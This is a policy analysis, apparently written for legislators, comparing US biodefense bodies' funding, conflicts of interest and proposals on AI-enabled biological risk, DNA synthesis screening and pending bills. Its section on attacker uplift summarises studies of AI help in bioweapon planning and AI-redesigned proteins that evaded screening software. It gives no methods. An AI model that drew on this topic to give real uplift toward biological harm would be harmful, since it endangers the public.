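D. A. Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Center in 1998. Most of its staff are researchers, and it has a stronger claim to scientific expertise than the Commission, whose authority comes mainly from its members' political careers. The Center also trains younger specialists through a fellowship and edits the journal *Health Security*.

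It does original research, which is the main thing it offers that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense does not. The Commission explains in an appendix to the 2024 Blueprint that it relied on meetings, interviews and existing documents, and used no statistical or other quantitative methods. That approach is reasonable for finding out which departments fail to cooperate, but less suited to estimating how well a vaccine or a detection system would work.

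The Center's researchers can also spend a whole paper on one policy, giving it more detail than the Commission can give each of its 185 action items. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines how the government could make companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders and customers for signs of danger. The options include using federal purchasing rules, adopting international technical standards and building up an industry of independent screening firms. Hopkins also argues that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell in the United States, screening could spread abroad without a treaty.

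The Center reaches politicians through joint letters, testimony by its director, Tom Inglesby, and exercises in which former officials play the people who would manage an outbreak. The participants in Clade X, a 2018 exercise about an engineered virus, included Tom Daschle, who was already a commissioner, and Susan Brooks and Margaret Hamburg, whom the 2024 Blueprint lists as commissioners. They had to choose between bad options as the fictional pandemic grew, which is probably more memorable than reading a report.

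### The Nuclear Threat Initiative

Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and the former senator Sam Nunn set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. While the Commission addresses nearly all its recommendations to the US government, NTI works with many governments, companies and scientists, because a dangerous pathogen could come from a laboratory anywhere. NTI has run pandemic exercises for senior officials at the Munich Security Conference.

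NTI also creates institutions itself, whereas the Commission would ask a government to create them. In 2024 it launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation in Geneva that develops tools and standards for screening DNA orders. Such an organisation can begin work without waiting for legislation, but it cannot compel companies to use its tools. Jaime Yassif, who leads NTI's biological programme, has also testified before Congress.

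The most visible joint project of NTI and the Center for Health Security is the Global Health Security Index, which they produced with the research arm of *The Economist*. The first edition, in 2019, rated 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks and ranked the United States first. Within months, COVID-19 exposed serious failures in the American response. The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories and plans, and could not measure how well its leaders would use them. The Commission addresses part of that gap through its interest in who is in charge.

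The Commission moved to the Atlantic Council to extend its reach abroad. This may bring its work closer to NTI's, though its best-known proposals still concern the U.S. federal government.

### Shared people and formal ties

Hamburg is the clearest personal link between the Commission and NTI. She was the first head of NTI's biological programme, ran the Food and Drug Administration from 2009 to 2015, and returned as the programme's interim head in 2021. NTI has also given the Commission money, making it the only one of the three other bodies with a documented institutional tie to the Commission.

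The 2024 Blueprint lists the people who spoke at the Commission's first 33 public meetings. They include Elizabeth Cameron, who ran NTI's biological programme between two periods at the White House, and Piers Millett, who now leads the Geneva organisation. They also include Tara O'Toole, a former director of the Center for Health Security, and Nancy Connell, a former senior scholar there. Inglesby is not on the list. The list gives affiliations for only a few people and no dates for when they spoke. The Commission may have invited O'Toole, for example, because she had also been a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security.

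The Commission and the Center have no apparent formal tie. They are interested in many of the same reforms, but such overlap is weak evidence of cooperation. For instance, the fictional attack in the 2024 Blueprint involves a modified Nipah virus, and the virus in Clade X also had features of Nipah. Specialists have worried about Nipah for years because it kills a large share of the people it infects, so both groups could easily have chosen it independently.

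The Commission and NSCEB seem to have even less contact. None of NSCEB's four legislators appears among the elected officials who spoke to the Commission, and no release title listed in NSCEB's *Latest Work* from April 2024 to November 2026 mentions the Commission. The nearest link is Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat who has spoken at a Commission meeting and leads the House's biotechnology caucus with Bice. The lack of contact is a missed opportunity for the Commission, since NSCEB's legislators could have introduced some of the Commission's proposals on laboratory safety or military biodefense.

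### Who pays for the Commission

On its website, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense names two current donors, the vaccine maker Bavarian Nordic and the foundation Open Philanthropy. The list still gives the Hudson Institute as fiscal sponsor, so it probably predates the Commission's move to the Atlantic Council in 2025. Past donors include two universities, the drug and vaccine companies Emergent, SIGA, Elusys and PharmAthene, and the industry's trade association, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. The website does not give amounts.

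Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is almost certainly the Commission's largest donor. HSToday reported that a $5.2 million grant, its fifth to the Commission, had brought the total above $13 million. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support* (2024) records another $4.6 million over two years, which is a large sum for the Commission's staff of five.

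The foundation has also supported the Center for Health Security and NTI's biological programme, and Yassif managed its biosecurity grants before she joined NTI. Because the three bodies share a major funder, a congressional office should not treat their agreement as fully independent, even if the foundation simply chose groups that already held similar views.

The companies' donations raise a more direct conflict of interest. Bavarian Nordic sells the US government a vaccine against smallpox and mpox, SIGA sells it a smallpox drug, and Emergent sells it vaccines against smallpox and anthrax. The Commission's 2024 Blueprint calls American investment in such products "dangerously insufficient". In December 2023 the Commission held a public meeting partly about how the government evaluates and selects smallpox products for the national stockpile. Bavarian Nordic's chief executive, Paul Chaplin,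 and a former chief executive of Emergent, Daniel Abdun-Nabi, are both listed as past speakers at Commission meetings. One of the commissioners, James Greenwood, ran the Biotechnology Innovation Organization until 2020.

None of this shows that donors wrote the recommendations. The government is often the only buyer for these products, so anyone who wants the country to have more of them will favour the firms that make them. Much of the Blueprint, including the sections on White House leadership and attribution, does nothing for vaccine sales. Still, a legislator should know who paid for advice to spend more on vaccines, and the Blueprint does not make that easy. It thanks "our donors" without naming them and describes their support as coming from academia, foundations and industry. Its list of the study's limitations covers only classified or otherwise unavailable information, not funding.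 The Commission does name its donors on its website, but a reader would have to know to look there.

NSCEB has stricter rules on gifts and conflicts of interest. Its founding law bars gifts of money, requires a record of any other gift, and tells members to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. But some of its commissioners are industry leaders, and it is asking Congress to spend at least $15 billion on their field.

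## What do these bodies ask Congress to do about AI and biology?

An AI model can give someone information or a design, but that person still has to produce the biological material, often starting with DNA ordered from a company. Most proposals to Congress therefore involve either AI developers testing their models for biological risk before release or DNA companies screening their orders and customers, known as synthesis screening. The Commission, NSCEB, the Center for Health Security and NTI have all backed some form of both measures. They differ mainly over whether the law should force companies to act. The Commission has asked for less than its own warnings seem to call for.

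### The Commission's 2024 recommendation

Recommendation 10 of the 2024 Blueprint concerns the risks of combining AI with the life sciences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warned that AI was reducing the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. It thought cloud laboratories, where customers order automated experiments over the internet, could reduce it further. It wrote that few federal departments were in a position to deal with these risks.

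The recommendation has three action items. Congress would amend the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 to give new duties to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Interagency Committee, which coordinates federal work on AI. The committee would have to:

- identify the risks and the regulatory questions that arise where AI meets the life sciences;
- develop a framework for assessing those risks, update it every year and send it to Congress with the current assessments;
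- send Congress a yearly strategy for reducing the risks, covering human oversight of AI, possible limits on the use of dangerous biological research in AI models, and cooperation with companies.

All three requests are for reports, and none would require an AI company to do anything. The strategy could lead to regulation, but only after the committee had identified the risks and built the framework, and the Commission set no deadline for starting that work. This was a defensible start in April 2024, when there was little experimental evidence about the danger and the Blueprint's example of an AI model producing something harmful came from chemistry.

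The Commission dealt with DNA orders separately, in Recommendation 8. It wanted the White House science office to update a screening framework every four years and the health department to keep a list of verified suppliers. Anyone with a federal grant for work involving synthetic DNA would have to buy from a supplier that followed the framework, but buyers without federal money could still buy from other suppliers.

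In its handbook of proposed hearings, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense suggested three House committees (Science, Energy and Commerce, and Armed Services) and three Senate committees (Commerce, Health, and Armed Services) for Recommendation 10. Members would ask how to assess the effect of text from language models on the planning of a biological attack, what safeguards exist, and which research should come first. The Commission proposed six witnesses, all federal officials or advisers and none from an AI company, although the companies know most about how their models behave.

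One of the six committees, House Energy and Commerce, held a subcommittee hearing on AI and biotechnology on 17 December 2025. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes the subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, who said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards and reporting systems were adequate. Another Republican, Dan Crenshaw, asked how AI could help find biosecurity risks. The subject was prominent enough by then that the committee had reason to hold the hearing without the Commission suggesting it.

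### The June 2026 meeting and the sixteenth priority

The Commission heard from AI companies directly at a public meeting in Washington on 4 June 2026. Homeland Security Today's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as participants. The Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026) describes an agenda of four panels. On one, AI developers and independent evaluators would discuss what safety tests had revealed. On another, security experts would consider how AI changes the options of states, terrorist groups and lone attackers. The afternoon panels were to cover defences beyond synthesis screening, and whether the government and outside evaluators could see enough of the computing and automated laboratories that AI models use.

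A month later the Commission added AI to the Apollo Program for Biodefense, its 2021 proposal for a government technology programme to end pandemics within a decade. The programme would cost about $10 billion a year and originally had 15 priorities, including vaccines, diagnostic tests and protective equipment. AI is the first addition. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Commission calls for six kinds of investment:

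- AI systems that forecast and detect outbreaks in people, animals, plants and the environment;
- AI help with diagnosis, the discovery of drugs and vaccines, and response planning;
- forensic tools that help trace a pathogen's origin and distinguish natural genetic sequences from AI-generated ones;
- watermarks and similar methods for tracing sequences to the design tools that produced them;
- secure facilities for testing AI models before deployment;
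- adaptable screening and monitoring of DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

The Commission also observes that "no mandatory federal framework yet exists" requiring developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. It then says the country has invested too little in the technology for evaluating models, but it does not ask for a mandatory framework. The update never mentions Congress, names no law to amend and gives no cost. The testing facilities would make evaluation easier, but a developer could decline to use them.

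The Commission may have deliberately left a request for regulation out of the Apollo Program, which is a list of technologies, and a legal duty to test models would achieve little until reliable tests exist. But the 2024 Blueprint, where such a request would fit, only asks a committee to study the options. Donna Shalala, the Commission's co-chair, told Homeland Security Today that without "deliberate investment and clear policy", AI could benefit attackers first. The Commission has described the investment in some detail but has said very little about the policy. Asha George's testimony on attribution was much more specific.

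The Commission may also have relied too heavily on AI companies. Its sources include three OpenAI announcements, two of them about a model the company offers for biology. The Commission cites the third, which OpenAI published on the day of the meeting, to support a passage about sharing information between companies and the government. AI developers probably need threat information to build good safeguards, and agencies need access to the models. But OpenAI would also benefit commercially if federal agencies used its products, and the Commission does not mention this.

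### How much does AI help a would-be attacker?

The Commission's strongest claim is about uplift, the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with help from an AI system. It says controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific training produce significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading AI model. It cites no study for this. It also says "that gap closed" over successive generations of models, but doesn't explain which gap it means.

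In a planning trial, researchers typically give some participants access to an AI model and others only ordinary sources, and experts then grade the written plans. Such a trial can test whether AI helps people find information, choose between methods and notice mistakes, but not whether they could carry out the plan. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words.

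Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this practical side in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This weakens any argument that infers a greater ability to cause harm directly from better plans. It is still consistent with the planning trials, since a person can write a better plan and fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

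A trial of this size can also miss a modest benefit, and a result for novices is weak evidence about trained biologists. In January 2024, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) thought the greater danger came from experts using biological design tools, which are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. In the papers collected as *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), they wrote that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, reasoning that the models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet and could not replace hands-on training.

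Even the mid-2025 models are now several generations old. Newer models reason better and can work through long tasks with less supervision, so they may be more useful to someone whose experiment has failed. Automated laboratories could also do some of the manual work. Practical skill may still be the main obstacle, but the only way to find out is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models.

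The Commission is therefore right to ask for repeatable trials with meaningful baselines. But in support it cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions for AI models. A high score shows what a model knows, not how much it helps a person.

The Commission has firmer support for its claim that synthesis screening needs to improve. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that screening software did not reliably detect. The Commission writes that each redesigned protein kept its function, but the researchers had only predicted this by computer. The Commission also omits that the researchers developed software updates that greatly improved detection. The study supports updating screening regularly more strongly than it supports regarding screening as obsolete.

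### What the other three bodies want

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) approached AI mainly as an opportunity. The last of its January 2024 staff papers lists 11 policy options, seven of them for promoting American innovation, such as shared biological data, dedicated computing power and a national network of cloud laboratories. Two concern oversight. Under one, agencies would work with AI developers and scientific journals on guidance for publishing potentially harmful computer code. Under the other, Congress would authorise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up an independent group to assess the risks of AI models. NSCEB staff wanted the group to work quickly so that it would not hold back innovation. They did not propose requiring developers to pass an assessment before releasing a model.

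On 9 April 2024, the Center for Health Security, NTI's biological programme, the Federation of American Scientists and an institute at Texas A&M University replied jointly to NSCEB. Their *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) welcomed many of the staff's ideas but asked NSCEB to put pandemic-scale risks first. The signatories were most concerned about AI that could make it easier to revive extinct viruses, or create new ones, that could cause a pandemic.

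Hopkins and colleagues wanted mandatory evaluations of highly capable models before deployment, and measures to reduce any pandemic-level risk that the evaluations found. They also wanted Congress to require all DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and all buyers to use suppliers that do so. They argued that focusing on this small set of risks would leave most work with AI and biology free to continue. This is a good answer to the worry about innovation, provided evaluators can identify the dangerous models without putting every harmless one through the same process.

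NSCEB's staff had also proposed comparing American biotechnology with its rivals', so that the United States would not lose its lead because of oversight. Hopkins and colleagues found such comparisons useful but thought the rules should be based mainly on protecting the public. The difference remained in NSCEB's 2025 report, which is mainly about competing with China. But NSCEB has moved closer to the other groups on DNA sales, since it now supports a bill that would make screening compulsory.

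NTI emphasizes international action more than the others do. Its AIxBio Global Forum brings together AI developers, biosecurity specialists and policy experts from several countries to work on common safeguards. Such a forum can influence companies that Congress cannot regulate, but they can ignore its advice. NSCEB's staff suggested a narrower group, perhaps within the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Commission mentions international partners in its update but doesn't propose a specific arrangement.

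The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones penalise careful companies. Screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less. Many companies accept this argument. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory synthesis screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the new duty would fall on the DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers' support is more significant, although Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large firms that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on smaller competitors.

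### The bills before Congress

The White House acted before Congress did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the government's 2024 screening framework, and the new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with a system that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

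The policy closely resembles the Commission's 2024 proposal for verified suppliers, but has stricter enforcement. Like that proposal, it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A later president could also withdraw it.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill that would close this gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would give the Commerce Department one year to write rules for everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the equipment to make it, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits. Companies could be fined up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also set up a programme at NIST to test biosecurity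 tools, and require a review of all federal biosecurity powers with a plan to fill the gaps.

The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) lists NSCEB and several DNA companies as supporters. NTI endorsed the bill separately. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it and hoped it would pass quickly. The Center had already raised compulsory screening in its 2023 comments on renewing PAHPA. The Commission is not on Cotton's list, but that does not mean it opposes the bill, and its July update cites the open letter calling for compulsory screening. The Commission has little to lose by endorsing the bill publicly, and its former legislators could help win votes.

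PolicySoup's bill tracker *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shows S. 3741 still with the Senate Commerce Committee, which received it in January. H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject, also has bipartisan support. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

A more modest bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), has made better progress. Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, sponsored it. According to the House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, NIST would study screening methods and convene companies and researchers to help develop technical standards. The standards would be voluntary. The House took the bill up in July 2026 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and BillTrack50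 records that the Senate received it on 21 July and sent it to the Commerce Committee.

The bill would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from fiscal year 2027 to 2031. The sum is small, but the November policy relies on NIST to write the standards and test the screening systems, and NIST has to do this work only if funding is available.

McCormick chairs the House Science subcommittee that held the biosecurity hearing of 16 September 2026. The witnesses were Anemone Franz, Joshua Hodges and Gigi Gronvall, whose school at Johns Hopkins houses the Center for Health Security. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) had already argued for industry-wide screening and praised the Cotton-Klobuchar bill.

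None of these bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. Legis1 reports that members of the House biotechnology caucus do not plan to push new legislation before the end of the year. NTI wants the sponsors and committee leaders to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress, by which time NSCEB will have closed. The combined bill should cover every supplier, whether the customer is American or foreign, and have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

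Compulsory testing of AI models is a harder request. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and it covers many dangers besides biological ones. The administration has so far concentrated on laboratories. In July 2026 it issued a policy on high-risk biological research that also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI. In Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, names researchers, institutions and funders, but not AI developers, as those who will be accountable for evaluating and reporting such research.
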